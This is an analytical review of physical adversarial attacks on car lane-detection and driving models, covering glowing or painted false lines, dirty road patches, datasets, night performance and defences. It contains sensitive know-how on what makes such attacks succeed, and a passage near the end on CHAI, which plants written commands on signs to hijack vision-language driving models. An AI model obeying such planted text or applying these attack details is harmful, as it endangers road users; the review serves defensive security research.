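A lane detector can report a false line without the car leaving its lane. A luminescent marking causes a lane departure only if five conditions hold. Someone has to reach the road and mark it, and the glow has to last until a car with automated steering arrives. The detector then has to make a similar error over many frames, and the controller has to follow it. Finally, the driver has to fail to correct the steering in time.

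If each of the five conditions held in 80 per cent of the attempts where the earlier ones did, all five would hold in about 33 per cent of attempts. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which attacks that caused misdetection more than 70 per cent of the time could still fail to affect the vehicle when its tracking, planning and control software was running.

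### The conditions for a glowing line

An attacker with paint has to work in the traffic lane of a public road, which is illegal and easy to notice. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) consider this a serious obstacle to attacks with stickers or graffiti. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* presents avoiding illegal road markings as an advantage of using shadows. Paint also stays on the road as evidence and is visible from every passing car, including those without automated steering.

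The common phosphorescent pigment loses about 90% of its brightness in the first hour of darkness, so a false line painted with it would be most likely to steer a car out of its lane early in the night.

The abstract by Mitra and colleagues covers only one of the five conditions, detection. Even for the test on an openpilot device, it reports no steering angle, distance from the lane centre or driver response, and it does not state whether the errors lasted from one frame to the next.

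A glowing line might not mislead a detector for long. The earlier contrast figures imply that an hour-old glow stands out less as the car approaches. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), a car gets from 100 to 30 metres away in 2.8 seconds, while the same piece of line loses about nine tenths of its contrast with the road. The detector might therefore follow the false line in the distance and return to the true one as the car gets closer, perhaps early enough for the controller to recover. This is only an inference from brightness, and a closed-loop test at night could settle it.

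### How long does the driver have?

Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is in the centre of a lane 3.6 metres wide, with 0.9 metres to spare on each side. If its heading differs from the direction of the road by an angle θ, it reaches the line after

t = w / (v × sin θ)

where w is the spare width and v the speed. At 25 m/s, a heading error of 1° produces a sideways speed of 0.44 m/s. The car crosses the line after about 2.1 seconds, during which it travels 52 metres.

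The last column of the table shows where the side of the car would be after 2.5 seconds, the reaction time that Sato and colleagues use.

| Heading error | Sideways speed | Time to reach the line | Distance travelled | Position after 2.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5° | 0.22 m/s | 4.1 s | 103 m | 0.35 m inside the line |
| 1° | 0.44 m/s | 2.1 s | 52 m | 0.19 m over the line |
| 2° | 0.87 m/s | 1.0 s | 26 m | 1.28 m over the line |

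The 2.5-second reaction time comes from California's handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 seconds to recognise a hazard and at least 0.75 seconds to act. Some British and American guidance uses three seconds. Jing and colleagues used 1.20 to 1.35 seconds in their Tesla study, and a driver that fast would respond to the 1° error with at least 0.3 metres to spare. The result for a small heading error therefore depends on the reaction time assumed.

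Sato and colleagues took their figure for driver reaction time from braking, not steering. They argue that it suits automated steering because the driver's hands are not actively controlling the wheel, much as a driver's foot is not normally on the brake. They also consider the figure conservative, citing a simulator study in which 40 per cent of drivers failed to avoid a crash that came 6.2 seconds after Tesla's Autopilot stopped working. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, an essay on cars that steer themselves under a driver's supervision, gives response times from a fraction of a second at best to tens of seconds in complex situations. But drifting out of the lane is a fairly simple situation, and a driver with both hands on the wheel would probably feel it turn.

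The outcome also depends on when the driver starts to react. A driver who distrusts an odd-looking line may take over before the car turns, but one who accepts it may notice nothing until the car has drifted 0.3 metres, which takes 0.7 seconds at 1°. Even with a reaction time of 1.35 seconds, that second driver would start to correct the steering just as the car reached the line.

The calculation assumes that the car turns at once and then holds its angle. In practice the angle builds up over time, and it may keep growing if the false line curves. According to comma.ai's documentation page *Safety*, the strongest steering openpilot permits moves the car one metre sideways in 0.9 seconds. At constant acceleration, the car would cover the 0.9 metres in the example in about 0.85 seconds. The page also requires that the car not change course too quickly for the driver to react safely, but 0.85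 seconds is shorter than any of the average reaction times above. The steering limit makes a sudden swerve less violent, but it doesn't guarantee that a driver can keep the car in its lane.

Cars are sometimes off-centre in their lane. In simulations without any attack, *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) recorded minimum distances of 0.07 to 0.63 metres between openpilot's car and the lane lines. At 0.07 metres, a heading error of 1° towards the line would take the car over it in less than a fifth of a second.

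When a controller steers midway between two detected lines, the midpoint has to shift by 0.9 metres to bring the side of the car to the edge of its lane. If the detector misplaces only one line, it has to be off by 1.8 metres. The detected lane would then be only as wide as the car, and software could easily reject it as implausible. If the detector misplaces both lines by 0.9 metres in the same direction, the lane keeps its normal width, so the error is harder to reject.

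### The Dirty Road Patch study

In 2020, Sato and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to steer a car out of a marked lane by altering the road surface. Their white-box attack used patches that looked like dirty road repairs, which they tested on openpilot when it still steered by detected lane lines. They kept the real lane lines visible and made every part of the pattern darker than those lines, so the attack did not depend on a stripe brighter than the paint.

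An error in one camera frame hardly moves a car. The vehicles in the study could change their steering angle by at most 0.25° every hundredth of a second. Even if one bad frame led the controller to request a steering angle of 90°, the steering would turn only 1.25° before the next frame arrived. At 72 km/h, that turn would move the car at most 0.3 millimetres sideways.

Sustained errors have a much greater effect. In a simple model of a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres and a steering ratio of 15, steering at the maximum rate moves the car sideways about 9 centimetres in ten frames and roughly 70 centimetres in twenty. The displacement grows at first with the cube of time, because the steering angle changes the heading and the heading changes the position.

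To simulate the closed loop, Sato and colleagues calculated the car's new position after each steering command and warped the recorded video to match it. Software then adjusted the pattern to bend the detected lane over the whole sequence.

The tests used 40 ten-second clips of real driving, half on highways and half on local roads, with attacks to the left and to the right in each, for a total of 80 scenarios. An attack succeeded if it moved the car sideways by 0.735 metres on a highway or 0.285 metres on a local road within 2.5 seconds. At these distances, a Toyota RAV4 that started in the centre of the lane would touch the lane line, counting its mirrors as part of its width. The patches succeeded in at least 97.5 per cent of scenarios, after 0.89 to 0.90 seconds on average. Unlike the time reported for the Tesla at the crossroads, these times are physically plausible, since even the highway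 distance would need a sideways acceleration of only about 1.8 m/s².

For comparison, Sato and colleagues drew a straight white line in the same area of road. They tried every combination of start and end points on a grid and kept the most successful. In the shortest area they tested, the drawn line succeeded in 2.5 per cent of scenarios and the patch in 66 per cent. In an area three times as long, the rates were 54 and 100 per cent. They concluded that a short added line can barely affect such a system where real lane lines are present. The drawn line was as white as the real ones, so a faint glowing line might do worse.

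They then tested other parts of the chain separately. In a miniature scene, openpilot's camera device viewed a printed patch. The software requested 24.5° of steering to the left, close to the intended 23.4°, compared with 0.9° to the right without the patch. The requested angle stayed between 20 and 24° in twelve lighting conditions from 15 to 1,210 lux. The camera was stationary, and even the dimmest condition was about 50 times as bright as a full moon, so the study provides little evidence about driving on unlit roads.

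In a closed-loop simulation, the attacked car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck from all 18 starting positions in each scenario. In a test with a real Toyota Camry, the researchers fed false lane-detection results into openpilot while the car drove at 45 km/h, instead of putting a patch on the road. The car hit cardboard boxes beside the lane in all ten trials with the attack and in none of ten trials without it.

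The Camry's automatic emergency braking never intervened. Its forward-collision warning sounded in five trials, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. The lane-departure warning did not activate because it used the same false lane lines as the steering. This is good evidence that a controller will follow a sustained error, but the test assumed that such an error would occur.

The researchers tested drivers' responses with an online survey in which 100 participants viewed still images from a driver's position and chose whether to take over. Fewer than 25 per cent chose to do so before the most conspicuous patch took effect. For the two less conspicuous patches, fewer than 15 per cent did so 2.5 seconds before the car would have left its lane, about the same as for a plain repair patch. The researchers excluded anyone who would have taken over on the unaltered road, and the participants did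 not feel a car begin to turn.

### Four detectors and a drawn line

The patch study attacked only openpilot's own lane-detection networks. In their 2021 comparison of four other detectors, Sato and Chen also ran closed-loop tests with the steering controller of openpilot 0.7.0 in 40 highway scenarios. For each scenario, they used a black-box method to search for the most effective drawn line.

The table compares the results with ordinary benchmark accuracy. Without an attack, the simulated car counts as departing if it strays more than 0.735 metres from the human driver's path. Under attack, it counts as departing if, within 2.5 seconds, it moves more than 0.735 metres from its own attack-free path in the direction the attacker chose.

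| Detector | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, drawn line | Departures, no attack | Departures, drawn line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT (anchor-based) | 94% | 78% | 20% | 90% |
| SCNN (segmentation) | 89% | 72% | 30% | 58% |
| UltraFast (row-wise) | 87% | 58% | 25% | 83% |
| PolyLaneNet (curve-fitting) | 72% | 68% | 5% | 30% |

LaneATT had the highest accuracy even with a drawn line, yet cars using it left the lane most often under attack. Cars using PolyLaneNet, which had the lowest accuracy on unaltered images, left the lane least often. SCNN ranked second in both accuracy and resistance to the drawn line, so Sato and Chen exaggerate when they describe the two rankings as completely opposite.

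The mismatch arises partly because the benchmark penalises parallel errors that may not matter to the car. In one dirty-patch attack, SCNN's lines curved heavily but scored 79 per cent, while PolyLaneNet's ran roughly parallel to the real lane and scored 76 per cent. The curved error is worse for the car because it can keep moving the path sideways until the car leaves the lane.

Other differences between the tests may have contributed. The accuracy scores came from TuSimple images, on which all four networks had trained, and the driving simulation used a different dataset with darker, lower-contrast images. LaneATT may have fitted the training images too closely, or its straight preset lines may make it especially sensitive to a straight stripe. PolyLaneNet's bias towards straight lines probably helped it on highways, which are mostly straight.

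PolyLaneNet was also less robust than the table suggests. Lines designed to mislead it steered the car out of its lane, in either direction, in 48 per cent of scenarios, but lines designed for LaneATT did so in 90 per cent when Sato and Chen tried them on PolyLaneNet. The 48 per cent rate was therefore low at least partly because the search had missed more effective lines.

The workshop paper *WIP* noted that Tesla had used segmentation and openpilot had used curve fitting, the two designs that best resisted drawn lines. It attributed these choices to careful design. Two companies and one network of each type are too few to establish that, and openpilot could equally well have chosen curve fitting because it needs little computation.

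In 2022, Sato and Chen proposed a driving-oriented metric, End-to-End Lateral Deviation, which requires simulating the whole drive. They also proposed an approximation that requires less computation, Per-frame Simulated Lateral Deviation. For luminescent markings, either would be more informative than a misdetection rate.

*LanEvil* used a criterion of this kind to test openpilot in the CARLA simulator without an attacker. Road damage alone moved the car more than 0.285 metres within 2.5 seconds in 92 per cent of frames. That distance is less than a third of the spare width in the earlier example, so a car can meet this criterion without leaving a wide lane.

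### Steering without lane lines

These older experiments depended on a direct link between detected lines and steering, which openpilot no longer has. comma.ai first offered steering by a directly predicted path as an option, then made it the default before the 0.9 series. With that change, openpilot stopped using the positions of detected lane lines to steer. According to *openpilot 0.9.7*, the network began to output the desired curvature directly in version 0.9.6.

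The success rates from 2020 and 2021 do not apply to current openpilot, because the dirty patches bent two detected lines in order to bend their midpoint, which the current software does not calculate. A patch or stripe would now have to change the predicted path itself.

The newer design still carries the risk. Its network learns from human driving, and people usually drive between painted lines, so the network can learn to use the lines even though nobody programmed it to.

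The shadow study supports this. Its simulations used openpilot 0.9.5, which already steered by a predicted path. The real car that left its lane carried a comma 3X, a device that went on sale after the change, so it presumably steered the same way. The lane in that test was unusually narrow, but the result is still more relevant to current openpilot than the success rates of the dirty patches.

Training may help the network recover from a brief error, because comma.ai disturbs the steering and the images in simulation so that the network learns to return to a sensible path. This could bring the car back if the false line disappears as the car approaches, but if the network still treats the false lane as real, the same training could make it steer towards the false lane's centre.

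The driving network in *openpilot 0.11* also uses two seconds of past images, at five frames per second. A false line in one of those ten frames may have little influence, but one that persists could appear in all ten in about the time the car in the example takes to reach it. Since version 0.9.7, the network has received its own previous curvature as an input. This makes steering smoother, but it might both delay an error and prolong it.

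Much less information is public about commercial cars. In 2020, Sato and colleagues knew of no open-source production system other than openpilot. Sato and Chen's description of the industry standard dates from 2022, and the evidence about Tesla's network comes from 2018 software, so neither shows how a car on sale today steers.

Lane keeping assistance is a partial exception. It has to estimate where the edge of the lane is before it can push the car back, so most versions probably still detect painted lines. A false line could trigger an unnecessary push on the steering wheel, but the driver is already steering and should be able to resist it.

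## Does training mostly on well-lit roads explain the failures?

A lane detector might fail on a glowing line because the images it was trained on contained nothing similar. Researchers call this kind of difference between training conditions and conditions in use a distribution shift. If that were the whole cause, manufacturers could solve most of the problem by adding the missing images. But if detectors rely on cues that an attacker can copy, such as a bright stripe on darker asphalt, more images of ordinary night driving would help little.

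### Lighting in the main datasets

TuSimple contains 6,408 images of American highways, taken in good weather at various times of day. Pan and colleagues describe its traffic as light and its markings as clear. The benchmark gives one score for all its test images, so a good score is weak evidence that a detector works at night.

CULane is about 20 times larger. It has 133,235 frames from more than 55 hours of video, with 88,880 frames for training and 34,680 for testing. Pan and colleagues divided the test images into a normal category and eight difficult ones, including night, crowded roads and dazzling light. The difficult categories make up 72.3 per cent of the test images. The training images come from the same collection of videos, so they probably include many night scenes too. Annotators also drew in lane lines that were not visible, which may teach a detector to report a line on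 little evidence.

*BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a dataset of 100,000 videos collected from drivers in New York, the San Francisco Bay Area and other parts of the United States, with one annotated frame from each. It reports roughly equal numbers of day and night videos. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (Becker, Weiss and Hübner, 2026) lists 27,971 of the 69,863 training images, or 40 per cent, as night and 36,728 as daytime.

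Those counts are approximate, because *Cross-Domain Car Detection Using Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (2019) found day images labelled as night and night images labelled as day. The lane annotations also have gaps. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) points to an unannotated solid white line that is clearly visible right beside the car. During training, such gaps penalise the detector for finding a real line.

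Training data may well contain too few images of unlit roads, even if it has enough night images overall. About 67 per cent of BDD100K's night images show city streets, 25 per cent highways and 6 per cent residential roads, and the dataset has no category for rural roads. Most of the city streets probably had street lamps, which largely mask a phosphorescent glow. The unlit roads where the glow stands out most probably appear least often in training.

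These three datasets probably contain no luminescent lines, because they come from China and the United States, while the road trials described earlier took place mainly in the Netherlands, Malaysia and Australia.

### Scores at night

The medium-sized model in *PoseDriver*, one of the detectors from 2025 and 2026, had an F1 score of 63.6 per cent on the whole validation set of OpenLane, another lane dataset, and 61.0 per cent on the night images. Its score in extreme weather was lower still, at 58.3 per cent. The overall score includes the night images, so the gap between day and night is probably a little wider than 2.6 points.

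Older results on CULane show a much larger gap if night images are compared with normal ones, which are the easy part of the test set. *Keep your Eyes on the Lane* (2020) lists a detector called SpinNet with an F1 of 90.5 on normal images and 68.1 at night, but its overall score was 74.2, only 6.1 points above its night score. As in den Otter's field test, glare did more harm than darkness in *Lane detection in complex scenes based on end-to-end neural network* (2020), where five sets of results range from 64.6 to 66.3 at night and from 58.5 to 61.5 in dazzling light.

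A lane detector can score low at night for reasons other than too few night images in its training set. Noise may erase a line from the image, and training cannot restore it. The night test images may also show busier streets or more worn markings than the day test images.

Yu and colleagues ran an experiment that partly separates these causes, although it tested detection of objects such as cars and pedestrians rather than lanes. They trained the same detector on three sets of 30,000 images and tested each version by day and at other times, including dawn and dusk. They scored each version by average precision, which reflects both how many objects the detector finds and how many of its detections are correct.

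| Training images | Score by day | Score at other times | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day only | 30.6 | 23.6 | 7.0 |
| Other times only | 25.9 | 25.3 | 0.6 |
| Random mixture | 29.5 | 26.0 | 3.5 |

Replacing the day-only set with the mixture raised the score at other times by 2.4 points, about a third of the original seven-point gap. Training entirely on the darker images did not raise it further. The gap in the middle row is small mostly because the daytime score is much worse. If lane detection behaves similarly, more night images would improve results at night, but not to the daytime level.

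Becker and colleagues tested an object detector trained on general photographs on BDD100K without retraining it. They measured how much its errors changed between conditions across a range of confidence thresholds. For vehicles, clear nights differed from clear days by 1.88 on their scale, compared with at most 0.44 between two samples of the same conditions. Daytime rain and snow differed from clear days by no more than 0.50. Choosing a separate confidence threshold for clear nights raised F1 by only 0.014, so an overcautious threshold was not the main problem.

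One proposed remedy for poor lane detection at night is to train on artificial low-light images, which SIM-CycleGAN generates. *Keep your Eyes on the Lane* reports that LaneATT outperformed SIM-CycleGAN on CULane's night and shadow images. This result shows that a detector can improve at night without a method designed for darkness. It does not show that artificial images are useless, because the two methods differ in more than their training data.

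The cars in den Otter's field test handled complete darkness well, although nobody outside the manufacturers knows what images those systems were trained on. In the lidar comparison described earlier, the copy of LaneATT trained on camera images did much worse in near darkness than in bright light. Evidence about one detector at night may therefore be a poor guide to another.

### LanEvil and its successor

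*LanEvil* (2024) offers a more controlled test of unfamiliar scenes. It trained five detectors from scratch on 40,000 simulated images of ordinary roads, then tested them on 50,292 images from 94 cases, with and without shadows, tyre marks and other illusions. As noted earlier, accuracy fell by an average of 5.37 percentage points and F1 by 10.70 points. The same simulator produced all the images, so a change of camera or country cannot explain these falls.

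Accuracy and F1 fell much more under severe illusions than under mild ones. At the mildest of five levels, accuracy fell by 2.61 points and F1 by 7.06, compared with 19.12 and 34.10 at the most severe. Some illusions resembled lane lines, such as the bright lines that sunlight casts through a railing. Others hid the real line, such as a vehicle in front of a marking. An average over all of them cannot show how much of the drop came from unfamiliar scenes and how much from features that looked like lane lines.

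Zhang and colleagues published the expanded benchmark, LanEvil++, in July 2026. It keeps the original images and adds two lane detectors, LaneFormer and CLRNet. With these included, accuracy falls by an average of 5.27 points and F1 by 10.49. The results for the other five detectors are unchanged, so the similarity to the original averages is not an independent replication.

The researchers call shadows the most disruptive illusion, which is true for accuracy. But reflections lowered F1 slightly more, by an average of 13.4 points compared with 12.8 for shadows and only 3.9 for road damage. The reflections include white and yellow streetlights at night, chosen partly because they match the usual colours of lane lines. The average also includes sunlight and reflections from vehicles, so it doesn't measure night-time performance alone. The severity levels also aren't on a common scale across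 categories, so reflections may have lowered F1 more only because the researchers made them stronger.

Other tests in the benchmark show how quickly a detector can adapt to an ordinary distribution shift. A version of LaneATT trained only on the simulated images scored 69.3 on CULane's real ones, compared with 76.7 for a version trained on CULane itself. Further training on just 100 real images raised the score to 74.0, closing nearly two thirds of the gap. On TuSimple, 100 images closed about half the corresponding gap.

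Training on simulated images without illusions also improved results on the simulated test set. A LaneATT model trained on TuSimple scored 48.3 on that set, and 62.9 after further training on the illusion-free images. Much of its initial difficulty therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the simulation. A researcher who trained a detector on real roads and tested it on simulated glowing lines could easily mistake these failures for an effect of the glow.

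Accuracy fell further on real photographs than in simulation. *LanEvil* used 1,400 real images with illusions, and a LaneATT detector trained on TuSimple scored 13.55 points lower in accuracy on shadows and 12.84 lower on reflections than on ordinary frames from the same recordings. Training on TuSimple's clear highways may have left the detector poorly prepared, but the real illusions may also have been stronger than the simulated ones.

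Attention Area Mixing, the training method in *LanEvil*, takes images that the detector handles badly, finds regions that strongly influence the network but contain no lane line, and pastes them into other training images. This raised accuracy under illusions by an average of 3.76 points for two detectors, compared with 1.24 for other methods. An improved version in LanEvil++ gained 4.23 points. If the pasted regions came from illusion-free training images, the detectors had learned to disregard misleading regions more generally. The gains would be better evidence that familiarity with illusions helps if the regions came from the illusions themselves.

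### Models that answer in words

LanEvil++ also tests four vision-language models for driving, which answer written questions about images. The benchmark has 1,596 short video clips, with questions about the road, the lane markings and what the car should do. GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, drafted the questions and answers, and people checked them. ChatGPT then scored how closely each model's answer matched the expected one.

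The vision-language models' score fell by an average of only 2.03 points when illusions were present. Shadows, which reduced the lane detectors' accuracy most, lowered this score by 0.56 points, while pedestrians and vehicles lowered it by 3.51. These small drops are not evidence that vision-language models find lanes more reliably, because a model can describe a street almost perfectly and still misplace a lane line. Zhang and colleagues describe the clips as test material but also mention fine-tuning the models on LanEvil++, so the models may have been trained on similar questions.

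Closed-loop tests gave very different results. LMDrive, which drives a simulated car with a vision-language model, strayed beyond the benchmark's 0.285-metre limit 77.5 per cent of the time with illusions and 11.25 per cent without them. On a miniature course, a small robot that steered using LaneATT completed 32 of 40 runs without illusions and 9 of 40 with them. The robot updated its steering only twice a second and used a very simple rule, so a car might recover more easily. A robot using a vision-language model completed 23 of 40 runs without illusions and 4 of 40 with them.

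None of these tests used luminescent markings, but they suggest that replacing a conventional lane detector with a larger model would not by itself solve the problem.

### Three explanations and what they predict

Training on too few night images, training without luminescent markings, and relying on cues that an attacker can copy could each contribute to the failures that Mitra and colleagues reported. These explanations predict different results, most clearly for ordinary paint.

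If the failures come from having too few night images in training, the detector should also have trouble with ordinary lines on dark roads. Adding night images should then help it detect both ordinary and glowing lines, even if none of the new images shows a glowing line. This explanation fits the low night scores of some research detectors but not den Otter's results in complete darkness.

If the detector fails because its training data lacks luminescent markings, it should find ordinary lines at night but miss glowing ones, including those nobody has tampered with. Adding ordinary night images should make little difference, while adding a modest number of images of glowing lines should help a lot. The rapid improvement with 100 real images in LanEvil++ makes this plausible, although adapting to a new kind of paint is not the same as adapting to a new camera or city.

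However, training mostly on well-lit roads does not easily explain why a detector follows false lines. A detector that rejected glowing paint as unfamiliar would also reject a false glowing stripe. To follow the stripe, it has to treat the unfamiliar material as a normal lane marking.

The detector's reliance on cues that can be copied explains the failures more naturally than training mostly on well-lit roads does. The detector responds to a stripe's contrast and shape, whatever produces its light, so it should make similar errors with ordinary paint, and even by day. A pattern that removes those cues could also hide a real line. More training images would help only if they taught the detector to use other cues, such as whether a line is consistent with the kerb and the rest of the road.

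A lack of night images in training probably did not cause all of the failures involving false lines, since some occurred in daylight. Detectors have accepted the sunlit stripes in *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack*, the stickers and projected lines that Sato and Chen cite, and the infrared lines drawn by Ju and colleagues.

Training mostly on well-lit roads is a weaker explanation when a detector misses real lines because someone has altered their texture. The alteration may remove cues that the detector needs, but it may also make an already unfamiliar line look even less like the training examples. Results for unaltered glowing lines would help distinguish these possibilities.

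Adding luminescent lines to the training data could also have an unwanted effect, because the image of a single stripe may not contain enough information to tell an official line from a counterfeit. If annotators label the luminescent lines as lane lines, the detector should get better at following official ones but may also become more likely to follow a false one. If they leave the lines unlabelled, the detector may learn to ignore real luminescent markings.

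### An experiment to separate them

Researchers could test the explanations by retraining the same detectors in two steps. They would first replace some daytime images in the original training set with night images of ordinary markings, including some on unlit roads. They would then replace some of those night images with images of unaltered luminescent lines. Keeping the total number of images constant, as Yu and colleagues did, would ensure that any improvement did not come from a larger training set.

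After each step, the researchers would test the same patterns in ordinary and luminescent paint on roads not used in training, including the equal-brightness comparison described earlier. The invented failure rates below illustrate the results expected for an altered line under each explanation.

| Main cause of failure | Paint | Original training | Night images added | Luminescent lines also added |
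|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few night images | Ordinary | 50% | 12% | 12% |
| Too few night images | Luminescent | 60% | 15% | 15% |
| No luminescent markings | Ordinary | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| No luminescent markings | Luminescent | 60% | 55% | 15% |
| Reliance on copyable cues | Ordinary | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| Reliance on copyable cues | Luminescent | 60% | 55% | 50% |

Real results would probably fall between these extremes. If night images lowered the failure rate with luminescent paint from 60 to 40 per cent, and images of glowing lines lowered it further to 25, both gaps in the training data would have contributed to the failures. The remaining failures could be due to copied cues, noise or blur. Tests with unaltered lines in both paints would show how many of those failures were unrelated to the pattern.

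The experiment should test both false stripes and altered real lines, since retraining could make a detector better at handling one and worse at handling the other.

The researchers would also have to allow for patterns that fit one particular network, because a white-box pattern exploits the network's parameters and any retraining changes them. Suppose a pattern causes failures in 60 per cent of trials with the original network, but in only 30 per cent after retraining on the same images from a different random starting point. A fall to 30 per cent after adding night images would then be no evidence that a lack of night images had caused the failures. The researchers should therefore include the repeat training as a control and design new patterns for each retrained network, as a determined attacker would.

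The *HG-Lane* dataset (2026) could make the work easier. It contains generated night, dusk, rain, fog and snow versions of normal CULane scenes, with 5,000 images for each condition, and keeps the original lane annotations. Training on its night images would change the lighting while leaving the road and traffic the same. But generated images may not reproduce the noise of a real night image, and they would be a poor substitute for photographs of real phosphorescent paint.

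Researchers could take those photographs using the method of *DarkDriving* (2026), which pairs day and night images from a closed test field, with the camera positions matched to within centimetres. Repeating a drive past ordinary and luminescent lines would give similarly matched images. They would also have to record how long the paint had been in the dark before each drive.

The number of trials needed depends on the size of the effect. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, about 17 independent trials per condition would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 60 to 15 per cent. Detecting a fall from 60 to 50 per cent would take about 390 per condition. Because frames from the same drive are not independent, the trials would have to cover different roads, patterns and nights.

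## Which defences could work, and what has been tested?

Mitra and colleagues call for robust defences but mention no test of one in their abstract, and there appear to be no published tests of any defence against luminescent markings. More work may follow, as the US National Science Foundation *CAREER* award that supported their study runs until June 2030, and its summary lists detecting attacks, limiting the damage and recovering safely among the project's aims. For now, the evidence on defences comes from other attacks, and a defence that stops a dirty-looking patch may not work against luminescent markings.

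### Noise, blur and adversarial training

One kind of defence alters every camera image before it reaches the detector, for example by adding random noise or blur. Many attacks depend on precise pixel values, which noise disturbs and blur averages out. Adversarial training changes the detector instead.

*Securing the Lane* (2025), a workshop paper listed by Graz University of Technology, tested these methods against patch attacks on lane detection in the MetaDrive simulator. According to its abstract, which gives no figures, Gaussian noise and adversarial training significantly reduced the attacks' success rates without lowering accuracy, while Gaussian blur was disappointing. The experiments used RESA, SCNN, ResNet50 and ERFNet. RESA and SCNN are segmentation networks for lane detection, but ResNet50 and ERFNet often serve as the first stage of such networks, so the list may describe combinations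 rather than four separate detectors. None of the four is an anchor-based, curve-fitting or keypoint detector.

Adding noise to the image did not help openpilot against the dirty road patches described earlier. *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025) lists its accuracy under that attack as 2.5 per cent, and about 3 per cent after adding noise, blurring the image, compressing it or reducing its range of colours. The patches may have resisted these changes because Sato and colleagues had optimised them over many frames and distances. It would also matter if the Graz-listed experiments added noise during training, because a network can then adapt to it.

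Adversarial training can also make a model much less accurate on ordinary images. MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested it on two traffic-sign classifiers attacked with shadows. One classifier's accuracy under attack rose from 56 to 69 per cent, but its accuracy on normal signs fell from 95 to 74. The other's accuracy rose from 23 to 60 per cent under attack and fell from 96 to 68 on normal signs. *Securing the Lane* found no such loss for lane detection, so the effect may depend on the task and on how many attacked images the training includes.

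Noise or blur probably wouldn't make a false glowing stripe much less effective, because the stripe doesn't depend on precise pixel values. In the earlier example, a line 15 centimetres wide spans 15 pixels at 10 metres, so a five-pixel blur would soften its edges but leave the middle bright. At 40 metres, the line is less than four pixels wide and blur would weaken it considerably, but it would do the same to a real line. Noise and blur might be more useful if Mitra and colleagues' attack relied on a fine texture fitted to one network.

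Adversarial training could include glowing stripes, but an official line and a counterfeit may look identical, which creates the labelling problem described in the previous section. An attacker could also switch to a pattern missing from the training data. The LanEvil training method, which pastes distracting regions into other images, depends less on any one pattern but raised accuracy by only a few points. Zhang and colleagues report a similarly small gain of 3.82 per cent from a related method for vision-language models.

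### Checking each detected line

Another approach checks the detector's output without changing the detector. Xu, Ju and Wagner (2021), in *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack*, built a small second network that classifies each detected line as real or fake.

The software fits a curve to the line and, at each point, cuts out a short strip of pixels at right angles to the curve. It stacks these strips into a straightened picture of the line, which removes the effects of perspective and bends. A network with only three layers then classifies the picture. The real training examples came from annotated lines in TuSimple, and the fake ones were curves that began on a real line and veered away from it with distance.

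Xu and colleagues tested this on LaneNet with two kinds of digital attack. One changed every pixel slightly, and the other changed a small patch by any amount. The check added about 10 per cent to the processing time. When set to reject about 4 per cent of true lines, it missed 3.9 per cent of the false lines from the first attack. When the attack also targeted the second network, the check missed 9.8 per cent.

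Adapting the attack helps more when the check has to raise fewer false alarms. When the check was set to reject only 1 per cent of true lines, it missed 16 per cent of the false lines from the ordinary attack and 50 per cent of those from the adapted one. But if the check rejected 4 per cent of true lines, a car that checks two lines 20 times a second would reject a true line once or twice a second, so the software would have to combine results from several frames before acting on them.

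This defence seems poorly suited to luminescent markings. Most of the fake curves in its training data presumably crossed bare asphalt, so the network could learn to reject a detected line with no stripe beneath it. A false glowing line does have a bright stripe beneath it, and its straightened picture would look much like that of a painted line. The check also can't restore a true line that the detector has missed, and altering an official marking is more likely to cause a missed line than a false one.

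### Vision-language models

MohajerAnsari and colleagues propose using a vision-language model as a second check alongside the conventional networks. The attacks in their paper were shadows on traffic signs, dirty road patches that target lane centering, and camouflage on vehicles. None involved glowing paint, although three of the researchers also worked on the luminescent study.

The paper claims that conventional networks lose 33 to 74 per cent of their accuracy under attack, while fine-tuned vision-language models lose less than 8 per cent on average. The first range combines different tasks. Two sign classifiers lost 39 and 73 percentage points, the lane detector CLRerNet lost 40 and a vehicle detector lost 33. The second figure is slightly too low, because in the paper's own results for six vision-language models, the average loss over the three tasks is 8.7 points when a separate copy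 of the model handles each task and 8.3 when one model handles all three.

For lane centering alone, the average loss with separate copies was 7.8 points, but it varied widely. NVILA-8B started at 99.5 per cent and lost 0.3 points, while MoE-LLaVA started at 96.9 per cent and lost 14.3 points. CLRerNet fell from 91 to 51 per cent on the same task.

That task was much simpler than lane detection. Each model received one simulated image and had to choose whether to steer left, right or straight ahead. A model could answer "straight" correctly while misjudging the centre of the lane by half a metre. All the models had trained on 6,000 images from the same simulator, so the results provide little evidence about a real road at night.

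It is also unclear whether the attacks tested the vision-language models adequately. The paper calls them black-box attacks but does not explain which network each patch was designed to mislead. If the patches were optimised against a conventional detector, the losses may be small only because the patches transferred poorly. An attacker who could query the vision-language model might find a better pattern. In closed-loop tests by Zhang and colleagues, ordinary road illusions made a car driven by such a model stray far more often.

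These models introduce another weakness because they can treat written words as instructions. The Drive's *Research Shows How Self Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (2026) describes an attack called CHAI, which puts commands on signs and succeeded in 81.8 per cent of simulated driving tests. A small robot in a hallway also followed a sign reading "Proceed Onward", even though its output mentioned a possible collision.

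Speed is another obstacle. LLaVA-7B took 851 milliseconds per image on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre processor, and in that time a car at 25 m/s covers 21 metres. NVILA took 80 milliseconds, in which the car covers two metres, but it occupies about 15 gigabytes. The researchers had expected LLaVA-7B to run faster with its numbers stored less precisely, but it slowed to 2.2 seconds at 8 bits and 11.7 seconds at 4 bits. Newer hardware and models may remove this obstacle, but speed alone would not make a model harder to mislead.

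### Lidar, maps and earlier frames

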